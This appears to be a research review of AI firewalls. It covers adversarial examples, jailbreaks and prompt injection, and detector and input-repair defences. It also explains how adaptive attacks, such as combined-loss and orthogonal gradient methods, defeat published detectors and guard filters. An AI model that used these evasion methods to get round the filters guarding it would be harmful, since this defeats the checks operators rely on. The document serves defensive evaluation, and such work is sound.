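# AI firewalls and system-level defences against adversarial inputs

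## What an AI firewall is and what it is meant to stop

An AI firewall is a filter outside a machine-learning model that monitors, blocks or changes the model's inputs and outputs. The name comes from the network firewall, a device or program that allows or blocks traffic between computers according to rules. Operators use AI firewalls because a model that does well on ordinary inputs can fail badly on inputs designed to make it fail, and because correcting the model itself is hard. Many systems pair the filter with a component that cleans suspect inputs or corrects the model.

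The problem of adversarial inputs is older than chatbots. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) trace it to theoretical work in 1988 and studies of spam filters in 2004. In 2013 two groups independently found an efficient way to construct adversarial inputs against neural networks, and most of the field's vocabulary comes from the following decade of work on image classifiers.

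### Adversarial examples

Suppose a classifier $f$ gives an image $x$ its correct label $y$. The attacker looks for a perturbation $d$ such that

$$\|d\| \le \epsilon \quad \text{and} \quad f(x+d) \neq y.$$

Here $\|d\|$ is the size of the change and $\epsilon$ is a limit that the researchers set in advance. The altered image $x+d$ is an adversarial example. A common measure of size is the largest change to any single pixel value, so a limit of 8/255 allows each value to move by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255. The attacker wants one particular wrong label in a targeted attack and any wrong label in an untargeted one. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) explains that the change is limited because a small enough change does not alter the image's true class, so if the classifier's answer changes, the new answer is an error.

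The best-known adversarial input comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy's *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). They took a photograph of a panda that GoogLeNet, an image classifier from Google, labelled correctly, and shifted its pixel values by 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image. A person cannot see the change, but GoogLeNet labelled the new image "gibbon" (reviewed in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, 2019).

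To find the perturbation, Goodfellow and his co-authors computed

$$d = \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big),$$

where $J$ is the cost that training minimises and $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. The gradient gives, for each pixel, the direction that raises the cost, and the attacker moves every pixel one small step that way. Their explanation of why so small a step is enough starts from a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If the $n$ weights have average magnitude $m$, and every input moves by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum moves by $\epsilon m n$. With 150,000 pixel values, an average weight of 0.01 and a step of 0.007, that comes to 10.5, although no single pixel has visibly changed. Random noise of the same size has no such effect, since its contributions cancel on average. A filter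 that looks for visibly damaged pictures will therefore miss these attacks.

The limit on the size of changes is partly for researchers' convenience. A malware author trying to evade a detector can make large changes as long as the program still works. Real attackers may not use gradients either. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial phishing-page detector that had marked 4,600 samples as uncertain. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among them, which attackers had made simply by cropping, masking or blurring images. Carlini and colleagues concede that tests with small perturbations are a poor match for real threats, but they argue that a model that fails one will almost certainly fail against a less restricted attacker too. On their view, passing such a test would still not show that a defence works against real attacks.

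### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

The two kinds of attack on language models that matter most are jailbreaks and prompt injection. In a jailbreak, a user gets the model to produce something it is meant to refuse. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, and these turn the model against its user's intent. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, distinguish the two by who is attacking whom. In a jailbreak the user works against the model's designer, while in a prompt injection an outsider works against the user. Some authors, including Vassilev's group, also speak of "direct" prompt injection when users themselves override an application developer's instructions, but "prompt injection" alone usually means the indirect kind.

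*Generative AI Security* (Zhu, Mu and colleagues, 2024) describes an early case in which a hidden prompt on a web page made Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, start answering in emojis. This was harmless, but a hidden prompt could also tell an assistant to spread falsehoods, and an attacker could do far more with an assistant that can send mail or move files. The paper compares the attack to SQL injection, in which text typed into a form reaches a database and runs as a command.

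Both attacks are built like adversarial examples, in that somebody searches possible inputs for one that the model handles wrongly. Nasr and colleagues regard them as cases of a problem that researchers had already studied for a decade. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, agree that the attacks come from that older problem but think that language models have made everything about it harder.

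Researchers studying attacks on image classifiers needed a size limit that kept the picture recognisably the same, because swapping a photograph of a cat for one of a dog is not an attack. This limit doesn't apply to jailbreaks, which have no original input to preserve. The model should never produce the forbidden output, whatever the prompt, so the attacker may write anything, at any length, over several turns of conversation. Success is also harder to define, because "harmful" has no formal meaning, unlike "wrong label". Prompt injection is easier to score, since an agent either sent the unauthorised email or did not.

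The search is also harder because text comes in discrete units, and one cannot nudge a word by 0.007. Nasr and colleagues note that a well-known gradient method needs 500 steps, with 512 queries to the model at each step, to optimise an ending of only 20 tokens (the word fragments a language model processes). That is 256,000 queries, and skilled people often do better by trial and error. This difficulty also hampers defenders. Developers of image classifiers can generate strong attacks automatically and test or train against them, but developers of language models have no comparably reliable tool, and their adversaries can still devise attacks by hand.

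Rando and colleagues also argue that even a rule as simple as never explaining how to build a bomb is hard to enforce, because a model can express the same knowledge in many forms and an attacker can break a harmful request into questions that are each harmless. They are answering the view that the rule's simplicity should make jailbreaks easier to prevent than attacks on a classifier, which must say "guacamole" for guacamole and never for a cat.

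### The firewall proposal

Zhu and colleagues suggested the AI firewall as a direction for research. It is a filter that would protect a black-box model, one whose internals the operator cannot see, such as a model rented over the internet. The firewall would monitor inputs for jailbreaks, perhaps learning new ones as they appear, and might rewrite the inputs. It could record what each user has sent to detect malicious intent that no single message reveals. It would also check the model's answers against a policy and might limit which tools the model can use.

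Their working example paired ChatGPT with the image generator DALL-E 3. ChatGPT takes the user's request and writes the prompt that DALL-E 3 receives, so it can enforce a policy on what pictures DALL-E 3 makes. Here the filter, ChatGPT, has a better command of language than the model it guards. They left open whether a smaller, cheaper model can guard a more capable one. An attacker could disguise a request so that the stronger model can still read it but the weaker filter cannot.

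For operators who hold the model's weights, the paper also proposes an "integrated firewall". It would monitor the model's internal states, where the activity of certain neurons may accompany unwanted output, and intervene before the answer is complete. It would also include fine-tuning, which means training the model further on known malicious prompts. The paper suggests that the two firewalls together would be stronger than either alone. These ideas were conjectures, since the paper sets out a research agenda and reports no experiments.

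Conventional computer security, in their account, assumes systems made of separate parts that behave predictably, which does not describe language models. Rule-based filters and blocklists work when a threat has a recognisable signature. An attack in natural language has none, because the attacker can rephrase, misspell or translate it, and many jailbreaks still work after translation. Fixed rules would miss these attacks and also block innocent messages. Programmers prevent SQL injection by keeping commands and data strictly apart, but a language model receives both as one stream of text and often has to infer its task from the data. Models are also harder to patch than ordinary programs. Engineers can replace a faulty function in a program, but a model's abilities are entangled in its weights, so editing one behaviour may disturb others.

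The argument is a reason not to rely on such tools alone. Until better defences exist, Zhu and colleagues recommend the traditional precaution of not letting these models take sensitive actions, such as spending money or disclosing secrets.

Companies had similar ideas. Huawei's 2018 *AI Security White Paper* proposed three layers of defence: countermeasures to known attacks, a more robust model, and a safe architecture around it. The proposal included one unit to filter the model's inputs and another to check its outputs. Robust Intelligence, a security company, sells a product called AI Firewall. Its undated web page, *Protect your AI applications with AI Firewall*, advertises rules that adjust automatically to the weaknesses its tests find in each customer's model, but gives no error rates.

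### Where a defence can act, and what it can do

A filter placed before the model can stop an attack before the model does any work, but it must recognise hostile intent from the input alone. A defence inside the model reads internal activations, often through a small trained classifier called a probe, so it needs access to the weights. A filter after the model has an advantage against jailbreaks because it only has to recognise a forbidden answer, not the trick that produced it. A defence can also work across queries. Many attackers test a model repeatedly before they succeed, and a defence that keeps a record of earlier requests may detect this even when each request looks innocent.

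Defences also differ in the action they take. A detector rejects inputs it judges hostile, so its false alarms leave some people's legitimate requests unanswered. Input repair, or purification, changes the input to remove the hostile part and then lets the model answer. The methods Huawei lists are adding noise, removing noise and passing the input through an autoencoder, a network that compresses an input and rebuilds it. Input repair turns nobody away, but it may degrade harmless inputs if the system applies it to every input. Model repair changes the trained model, or adds a module to it, to correct failures that testers have found. The correction stays in place for every later input, as does any damage it does to the model's other abilities.

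A guard classifier is a separate model that labels a language model's inputs or outputs as allowed or not allowed.

### What the attacker knows

Any claim that a defence works presupposes an attacker with certain goals, knowledge and powers, which security researchers call the threat model. Three levels of access recur:

- **Full knowledge (white-box).** The attacker has the model's architecture and parameters, can observe its internal states and can compute gradients.
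- **Scores only.** The attacker can send inputs and receives the probabilities that the model assigns to each label or token. From these an attacker can estimate the gradients without seeing the model.
- **Answers only.** The attacker receives just the final label or text. Attacks still work, though they usually need more queries.

Attackers can fool a classifier without inside access to it. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent attacks of this kind typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker can also train a substitute model, build adversarial examples against it, and use them on the real target, since different models often make the same mistakes.

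Carlini and colleagues say that a defender should assume the attacker knows a filter is there and how it works, following a principle that the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs stated in 1883. The defender may still keep a small secret, like an encryption key, provided that it is easy to replace and that nobody can work it out by querying the system. Fresh random numbers for each input satisfy both conditions, but a fixed random offset added to every output does not, because an attacker can find it by subtraction.

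### Measuring success and error

The attack success rate is the share of attack goals that the attacker achieves within a stated budget of queries, computing time or perturbation size. The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that a filter wrongly flags. Neither figure means much alone, since a filter that blocks every input has an attack success rate of zero and a false positive rate of 100%. Most filters score each input and reject those above a threshold. The operator can move the threshold to lower one error rate, but this raises the other, and Carlini's group recommend publishing the whole curve of that trade-off.

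A filter with a low false positive rate can still block more harmless requests than attacks. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, of which 1,000 are hostile, and its filter catches every attack but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It will block 9,990 harmless requests a day, about ten of every eleven it blocks.

Attack success rates for language models are open to doubt. Researchers usually have another language model judge whether an answer was harmful, and Rando and colleagues point out that many such judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is useless. Conversely, a defence looks better than it is when its output filter resembles the judge, because the filter blocks the answers the judge would have marked as harmful.

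A defence's test results depend heavily on how the testers choose their attacks. A static evaluation uses a fixed set of attacks written without regard to the defence, while an adaptive attacker studies the defence and designs or revises attacks to beat it. The difference matters when a defence makes the model's gradients useless to an attacker, which researchers call gradient masking. Standard gradient attacks then fail and the defence scores very well, but the adversarial examples still exist, and an attacker can find them by using queries or a substitute model.

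This is why researchers judge a defence by its worst case. In the notation used above, Carlini and colleagues write the quantity of interest as

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|d\| \le \epsilon} L\big(f(x+d),\,y\big)\Big],$$

where $L$ measures how wrong the answer is. The average runs over ordinary inputs, but for each input the formula takes the most damaging perturbation the attacker could choose. Sampling does not reveal that maximum. If a system fails once in a billion random trials, a million trials have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault, while an attacker goes looking for it. In practice nobody can compute the maximum exactly either, so testers substitute the best attack they can devise. Their result is only an upper limit on how robust the defence is, and a cleverer attack may lower it.

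Repetition also helps the attacker. If a filter stops 99% of attempts and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 200 has about an 87% chance of getting at least one through.

Researchers disagree about how strictly to apply the standard. Zhu and colleagues accept that perfect security is out of reach and think making attacks harder can be enough. Nasr and colleagues are stricter, arguing that a defence does not offer the kind of security that cryptography does if a cluster of graphics processors can break it in a day. The appropriate standard depends largely on how much an attacker gains from a single success. A filter for offensive jokes is mostly effective if it stops most of them, but a single failure could be enough to cause serious harm when a filter is meant to block instructions for a weapon.

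## Detectors that reject suspicious inputs to image classifiers

A detector computes a score for each input and rejects the input if the score is above a threshold. Otherwise, the system returns the classifier's answer. An attacker therefore has to fool the classifier while keeping the score below the threshold. Many researchers turned to detectors around 2017, after most attempts to make classifiers themselves robust had failed, because detecting an attack looked easier.

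The defender usually sets the threshold using clean images. A defender willing to reject 5% of clean images computes the score for a large set of them and picks the value that only 5% exceed. Finding a score that separates clean images from adversarial ones is harder.

Most of the experiments use three image datasets. MNIST holds 70,000 small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour pictures of ten kinds of object, each 32 pixels square. ImageNet holds larger photographs in many more categories.

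### Three kinds of score

The most direct approach is to train a second network to tell adversarial images from clean ones. The defender attacks the classifier, collects the adversarial examples and trains the detector on both kinds of image. The detector's score is its estimate of how likely an image is to be adversarial. Kathrin Grosse and colleagues built a variant that gives the classifier an extra class for adversarial images, and Jan Hendrik Metzen and colleagues trained a detector on the activity of the classifier's inner layers instead of on pixels. Both caught nearly all examples from simple attacks such as Goodfellow's one-step gradient method. However, such networks may learn to recognise only known attacks.

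A second kind of score measures distance from normal data. The last hidden layer of a classifier turns an image into a list of numbers, its features, and images of one class tend to have similar features. Reuben Feinman and colleagues proposed to check whether a new image's features lie near those of training images with the same label. If the classifier gives image $x$ the label $t$, $X_t$ is the set of training images with that label, and $h(x)$ stands for the features, then the density around $x$ is

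$$K(x) = \frac{1}{|X_t|}\sum_{s \in X_t} \exp\left(-\frac{\|h(x)-h(s)\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ sets how fast a training image's influence fades with distance. A panda that the classifier calls a gibbon should lie far from the real gibbons. The detector therefore rejects images with a low density, which amounts to using $-\log K(x)$ as the score.

Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, proposed a third kind, which compares two predictions of the same classifier. The classifier labels the image and then a simplified, or "squeezed", copy of it. One way to squeeze an image is to reduce its colour depth, for instance from 256 levels per channel to 32. Another is to replace each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood. A clean image should get almost the same prediction both times, while a delicate perturbation may not survive the squeezing. With $p_i(x)$ for the probability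 of class $i$ and $q(x)$ for the squeezed image, the score is

$$s(x) = \sum_i \big|p_i(x) - p_i(q(x))\big|.$$

The score runs from 0, when the predictions are identical, to 2, when each assigns all its probability to a different class. A detector with several squeezers uses the largest of their scores.

On CIFAR-10, the best combination of squeezers, with a threshold of 1.1402, rejected 84.5% of successful adversarial examples from eleven attacks and 4.9% of clean images. The corresponding figures were 98.2% and 4.0% on MNIST, and 85.9% and 8.3% on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 detector caught every example from some of the most refined attacks but only 21% of those from the one-step gradient method. Xu and colleagues thought this was probably because crude attacks make larger changes and squeezing is best at removing small ones. None of the eleven attacks was designed to evade the detector.

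### The combined loss

An attacker who knows the detector can treat it as one more thing to optimise. Instead of looking for an image $x'$ that fools the classifier, the attacker minimises

$$L(x') = L_f(x') + \lambda\, L_D(x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x'-x\| \le \epsilon.$$

Here $L_f$ is low when the classifier is wrong, $L_D$ is low when the detector accepts the image, and the weight $\lambda$ sets how much $L_D$ counts.

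In this invented example, a three-class classifier has a feature-squeezing detector with a threshold of 1.14. Let $L_f$ be the probability of the true class, cat, minus the highest probability of any other class, so a negative value means the classifier is wrong. Let $L_D$ be the amount by which the detector's score exceeds the threshold, or zero if it doesn't.

| Image | Prediction (cat, dog, frog) | Prediction after squeezing | $L_f$ | Score | $L_D$ |
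|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90, 0.08, 0.02 | 0.85, 0.12, 0.03 | 0.82 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Altered image A | 0.03, 0.95, 0.02 | 0.80, 0.15, 0.05 | −0.92 | 1.60 | 0.46 |
| Altered image B | 0.30, 0.65, 0.05 | 0.70, 0.25, 0.05 | −0.35 | 0.80 | 0 |

An attacker who ignores the detector minimises $L_f$ alone and gets image A, which the detector rejects. With $\lambda = 1$, image A still has the lower total, at −0.46 compared with −0.35 for image B. With $\lambda = 2$, image A's total rises to 0.00 while image B's stays at −0.35, so the attacker chooses image B, which the classifier labels a dog and the detector accepts. Squeezing restores the correct label for image B, but the predictions before and after squeezing differ by less than the detector's threshold, which has to be high to avoid rejecting clean images.

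A real attacker has to search for an adversarial image, usually with projected gradient descent. This method takes many small steps along the gradient of the loss and after each one pulls the image back inside the permitted limit. If part of a detector has no useful gradient, for example because it rounds colours, attackers replace that part with a smooth approximation or restart the search from many random points.

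The weight also matters in practice, because a step that lowers one loss may raise the other. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski et al., 2021) describes an attack that does not use the sum. Each step lowers only one of the two losses, and the attacker first removes the part of the step that lies along the other loss's gradient. The attack reduced classifiers behind four leading detectors to 0% accuracy, and the detectors flagged none of the images.

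Within months, Warren He and colleagues used a combined-loss attack against feature squeezing. They added the squeezing score to the attacker's loss and reported success on every MNIST image in their untargeted test. Xu and colleagues reran the attack against a newer version of the detector with a much lower threshold, and it succeeded on 68% of images. When they limited the change to any pixel to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, success fell to 1%. That 1% is weak evidence for the defence because they tested only on MNIST and seem to have cut finished perturbations down to the limit, whereas a real attacker would search within the limit from the start. Varying the colour cutoff at random reduced the 68% to 17%, but an attacker who prepared for three cutoffs at once raised it to about 47%, with more visible damage to the images. The next year, *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary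 Strength* (2018) showed that existing attacks could get past the joint detector with little visible distortion if the attacker increased their strength.

### Ten detectors in 2017

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers, including the second networks and the density score. They tested each detector against three attackers. The first does not know that the detector exists, the second knows everything about it, and the third knows its design but has to train a copy. They measured how much an attacker had to change an image, using the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

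Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their designers had reported even against the first attacker, who only used a stronger standard attack. On CIFAR-10, Grosse's detector and a similar one had to reject 40% of clean images to catch 70% of attacks. Metzen's detector, which had caught 99% of the examples from simple attacks, now caught 81% and wrongly rejected 28% of clean images. The density score, which treats higher density as more normal, failed on CIFAR-10 because the adversarial image had a higher density than the original in 80% of cases.

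The fully informed attacker defeated all ten detectors. When the detector was a second network, Carlini and Wagner combined it with the classifier into a single function with an extra "adversarial" class and attacked that function. The attack succeeded every time against Grosse's detector on MNIST, and the average distance between original and altered images rose only from 2.05 without a defence to 2.26 with it. The density score did better on MNIST, raising the distance to 3.81, where a person can begin to notice the changes.

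The most resistant detector switches off a random selection of the network's units, repeats the prediction about 30 times with different selections, and rejects the image if the predictions vary too much. The first combined loss failed against this detector, which still caught 60% of the attacks. Carlini and Wagner traced the failure to their own loss function, whose detector term varied so widely in size that no single weight suited it. They then searched for images that many randomly thinned networks would all put in the same wrong class, which also keeps the variation small. This succeeded 98% of the time, so the first result had overstated the detector's protection. On CIFAR-10 the attacker had to change images about five times as much as without the defence, but people still could not see the difference.

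Keeping a detector secret added little protection. An attacker who trained a copy of Grosse's detector on separate data, then designed inputs to fool the copy, also fooled the real detector 98% of the time. For the density score, 5% of the training data was enough to mount this kind of attack.

Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed detecting adversarial images with principal component analysis, which rewrites an image as a sum of patterns, ordered by how much they vary across the data. Adversarial MNIST digits made unusually heavy use of the patterns that vary least. Carlini and Wagner found that these patterns mostly describe the border of the image, which is almost always black in MNIST and which standard attacks brighten slightly. The difference came from the way MNIST's makers had centred the digits. It disappeared on CIFAR-10, and an attacker could avoid it on MNIST by leaving the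 border unchanged.

The evaluation mistakes were mostly simple. Designers had tested against weak attacks, often on MNIST alone, and not against attackers who knew about the detector. Some reported only overall accuracy, which can hide a false alarm rate too high for the detector to be useful. Carlini and Wagner asked designers to report at least the share of attacks caught when 1% of clean images raise an alarm.

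### Defences that had passed adaptive tests

Researchers followed much of this advice. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) recommended that designers who change a defence after an adaptive test retest it with an attack made for the new version. It also recommended counting a defence as having failed on an image if any of several attacks succeeds. If two attacks each fool the classifier on a different half of the images, accuracy is 50% against each attack but 0% when they are scored together.

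By 2020, nearly all papers proposing a defence tested it against adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen such defences from leading conferences and bypassed them all. Five of the thirteen included a detector, and one of those five was for speech recognition. The attacks used only known techniques, so the flaw in the original tests was how those techniques had been applied.

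One detector, by Kevin Roth and colleagues, adds random noise to an image and rejects it if the class scores shift too far towards another class. It can detect standard attacks in one of two ways. Attacks that stop at the nearest error leave the image close to the boundary between two classes, where noise pushes it back. Attacks that go as far as they can produce abnormally confident predictions, and noise lowers that confidence. Roth's group had tested an attack that averaged over the noise, but this removed only the first of these signs. Tramèr and colleagues instead searched for a perturbation that would make the image's class scores match those of a clean image from another class, so that any statistic computed from the scores would look normal. Roth's group had claimed a detection rate of 71.4% on CIFAR-10 for changes of up to 8/255. When the new attack also averaged over the noise,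 the rate was 0%, lower than the false-alarm rate on clean images.

Shengyuan Hu and colleagues combined two tests that seem to conflict. An image must keep its label under noise, but it must also be close enough to another class that a short attack would change the label. Their own adaptive attack added four losses with a weight on only one of them, so one term could easily outweigh the rest. In a simpler attack, Tramèr and colleagues made an image that the classifier got wrong with high confidence, then blended it back towards the original until it passed both tests. This reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0%, and the detector flagged none of the adversarial images.

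The third case is more worrying because Xuwang Yin and colleagues had seemed to do everything right. Their defence has one detector per class, each trained on adversarial examples. Their adaptive attack fooled the classifier and then raised the highest score among the wrong classes' detectors. But an attacker only needs to get past the detector for the class the classifier has chosen, so the attack wasted part of its limited perturbation. Aiming at each wrong class in turn reduced accuracy under attack from 30% to 11% in one version of the defence and from 55% to 37% in another, with 5% false alarms. The second version kept some robustness, though less than plain adversarial training, in which developers train the classifier itself on adversarial examples with their correct labels.

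Tramèr and colleagues concluded that no automated tool can replace an attack designed by hand for each defence. A later benchmark, *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), measures how well such defences can be broken without human help.

### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) gave a general reason to doubt that these detectors failed only because no one had yet found a good score. He proved that a detector robust at distance $\epsilon$ can be turned into a classifier robust at distance $\epsilon/2$, although the classifier is extremely slow.

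A detector in this proof includes the classifier it protects, so it either labels an image or rejects it. It is robust on a clean image $x$ at distance $\epsilon$ if it labels $x$ correctly and, for every image within $\epsilon$ of $x$, either gives the correct label or rejects the image. Requiring a correct label for $x$ rules out a detector that rejects everything. The requirement for a robust classifier is stricter, because it must label every image within its distance correctly and cannot reject any.

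The slow classifier receives an image $z$, which an attacker may have altered, and works as follows:

1. Run the detector on $z$. If it gives a label, return that label.
2. If it rejects $z$, search all images within $\epsilon/2$ of $z$ for one that the detector accepts, and return that image's label.
3. If there is no such image, return a random label.

To see why this works, take a clean image $x$ on which the detector is robust at distance $\epsilon$, and let the attacker move it to some $z$ at most $\epsilon/2$ away. If the detector accepts $z$, the label is correct, because $z$ lies within $\epsilon$ of $x$. If it rejects $z$, the search is bound to find something, because $x$ itself lies within $\epsilon/2$ of $z$ and the detector accepts $x$. The search may come across a different image $z'$ first. But $z'$ is at most $\epsilon/2$ from $z$, and $z$ is at most $\epsilon/2$ from $x$,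 so by the triangle inequality

$$\|z'-x\| \le \|z'-z\| + \|z-x\| \le \tfrac{\epsilon}{2}+\tfrac{\epsilon}{2} = \epsilon.$$

The detector accepted $z'$ within its guaranteed distance, so the label is correct too. The slow classifier is therefore right on every image where the detector was robust. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

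The classifier is impractical because of the search in step 2. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and each can take up to nine settings within a limit of 4/255, so there are up to $9^{3072}$ images to examine.

The result also holds in reverse. Given a classifier robust at $\epsilon/2$, one can build a slow detector robust at $\epsilon$ by rejecting any image that has a differently labelled neighbour within $\epsilon/2$. However, this detector also rejects clean images on which the classifier was not robust.

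Tramèr used the theorem to check published claims. A detector that claims 90% robustness on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 implies a slow classifier with 90% at 4/255, when the best known classifier reached about 79%. Of 14 published detectors, 12 implied a classifier better than any known at the time, and none of their authors had announced such a breakthrough. Six of the detectors already described were among the 14:

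| Detector | Images | Limit $\epsilon$ | Claimed robustness at $\epsilon$ | Best known classifier at $\epsilon/2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues | MNIST | 0.5 (per value, on a scale from 0 to 1) | at least 98% | 94% |
| Feinman and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 2.7 (total distance) | at least 43% | 36% |
| Yin and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 1.7 (total distance) | at least 90% | 66% |
| Roth and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 (per value) | at least 66% | 79% |
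| Xu and colleagues | ImageNet | 1.0 (total distance) | at least 67% | 54% |
| Hendrycks and Gimpel | ImageNet | 10/255 (per value) | at least 76% | 30% |

Most of the 14 detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks, which is the most likely explanation for the gap. One that was tested against an adaptive attack was claimed to be robust on MNIST to changes larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker who can make changes that large can turn one digit into another, so the attack used in the test must have been weak.

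The check can expose implausible claims, but passing it does not confirm that a claim is true. Roth's detector was one of the two that passed, yet its detection rate fell from 71.4% to zero.

The theorem also doesn't prove that good detectors are impossible. Robust classification might be much easier with unlimited computing time, and then the existence of a fast, robust detector would not imply anything surprising. Tramèr thinks this is unlikely because classifiers seem to be limited by a shortage of training data, and his construction needs no more data than the detector did. Adversarial training already reaches 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images, but robust accuracy is lower on new images.

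The factor of two is also a real gain for detection in certified defences, which come with a mathematical proof that no change within the limit can succeed. The best certified classifier Tramèr cites was robust on 39% of CIFAR-10 images at a distance of 4/255. A certified detector that runs at a practical speed was robust on 37% at 8/255, twice the distance.

The proof needs a measure of distance that obeys the triangle inequality. The usual measure for adversarial patches, which are stickers that cover part of a scene, does not obey it, and a jailbreak has no original input to measure from. The definition of robustness is also open to question, because it lets a detector reject any altered image without penalty, however slight the change. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023) instead penalises rejection by an amount that depends on the size of the change. *Two Heads are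 Actually Better than One* (2023) uses the theorem to develop a learning method that combines rejection with access to the unlabelled test images and, in theory, needs less data to become robust.

### Detectors published in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still publish new detectors, and some still don't test them against attacks designed to evade them. *FeatureLens* (2025) feeds measured properties of an image to a simple classifier. It reports robust detection, but its tests use gradient attacks and a ready-made set of adversarial images, neither of which targets the detector. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) screens images for vision-language models, which process pictures and text together. It follows good practice by setting its threshold on clean images, with a target false-positive rate of 2%. It then tests the detector on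 familiar data, unfamiliar data and an unfamiliar attack. An unfamiliar attack is a harder test than a familiar one, but the evaluation is still static because the attack is not adapted to the detector.

Evaluations also continue to miss false alarms. *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation* (2025) re-examined a detector from a spotlight paper at a major 2018 conference and found that its original test set contained only adversarial examples, so a detector that rejected every image would have scored perfectly.

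Other recent work does assume that the attacker knows about the detector. *Learning to Verify* (2026) warns that detectors may fail when the attacker's loss includes the detector's score, and calls for testing each detector with direct attacks. *GraphRectify* (2026), a method for transferring a detector from one network to another, uses attacks on the classifier and detector together for its final test. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that a detector trained on a single attack still performs well against four others, and adds a separate test with attacks aimed at the detector. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) trains the detector against such attacks from the beginning, alternating between finding images that evade the detector and updating it to catch them.

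An adaptive test can still be weak. *USAD* (2026) checks whether a batch of images differs statistically from clean data. In its adaptive test, the attacker maximises the classifier's loss minus the detection statistic. The formula, as written, has no weight between the two terms, and the procedure comes from an earlier paper on a different defence. Tramèr and colleagues criticised both practices in 2020. If the two terms differ much in size, the attack may optimise one at the expense of the other, which would make the detector look better than it is.

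*A Few Large Shifts* (2025) describes a detector that looks for inconsistencies between a network's layers, and reports some of the most striking results under an adaptive attack. With the detector added, the strongest of three adversarially trained classifiers withstood 83.1% of attacks, up from 55.9%. The weakest withstood 77.4%, up from 6.8%, so nearly all of its protection came from the detector. On CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 8/255, a result that high would imply that the network and detector could be turned into a slow classifier about as robust at 4/255 as the best Tramèr could find in 2021, even though the network alone withstands only 7% of attacks. That is possible, but the attack may also have been too weak. Nearly all of the thirteen defences broken in 2020 had also passed adaptive tests by their own designers, so the newer claims should be treated as provisional until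 outsiders have seriously tried to break them.

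## Modules that clean the input before the model sees it

An input-repair module, unlike a detector, lets the classifier answer even when an image looks suspicious. An operator can train the module once, often on ordinary images alone, and put it in front of models that would be expensive to retrain. As with a detector, an attacker who knows about the module can attack it and the classifier as one network. Much of the research on input repair is about how to run this attack properly, because many early tests ran it badly.

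### MagNet

Meng and Chen (2017), in *MagNet*, combined rejection with repair. They assumed that the natural images for a task fill only a thin region of the space of all possible images, and that adversarial examples lie outside it. On their account, a classifier errs on such an image for one of two reasons. The image may be far from any natural image, and the classifier must assign it a class because it has no option to reject it. Alternatively, the image may be close to natural ones, but the classifier generalises badly there.

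MagNet uses autoencoders against both problems. Meng and Chen trained them to rebuild clean images with little loss. If $ae(x)$ is the rebuilt copy of image $x$, the reconstruction error is

$$E(x) = \|x - ae(x)\|_p ,$$

where $p$ selects the measure of distance. The error should be small for images like those in the training set and larger for others, so the detector rejects $x$ if $E(x)$ exceeds a threshold. On MNIST they set the threshold so that each detector rejected at most 0.1% of clean validation images. On CIFAR-10 they added detectors that compare the classifier's predictions for $x$ and $ae(x)$, much as feature squeezing does, because some adversarial images have small reconstruction errors. An image that passes every detector goes to the "reformer", which is also an autoencoder, and the classifier labels the rebuilt copy instead of the original.

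Meng and Chen argued that MagNet's detector and its image-rebuilding step each handle attacks that the other misses. The attack they studied most closely lets the attacker set how confident the classifier should be in the wrong label. High confidence requires large changes to the image, which raise the reconstruction error and trigger the detector. Low confidence requires only small changes, which rebuilding the image usually removes. Protection on CIFAR-10 dipped at intermediate confidence, but MagNet still rejected or correctly classified more than 80% of adversarial images at every setting.

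Those results assume an attacker who knows the classifier but does not account for MagNet. Even against such attackers, MagNet's protection was uneven. Hsu, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *On the Utility of Conditional Generation Based Mutual Information*, used an attack that also penalises the sum of the absolute pixel changes. At the attack's most effective settings, MagNet stopped only 9.7% of the adversarial images on MNIST and 26.2% on CIFAR-10. When they reran the attack Meng and Chen had used, with networks they had trained themselves, MagNet's success on CIFAR-10 fell to 48.0% at one medium confidence setting.

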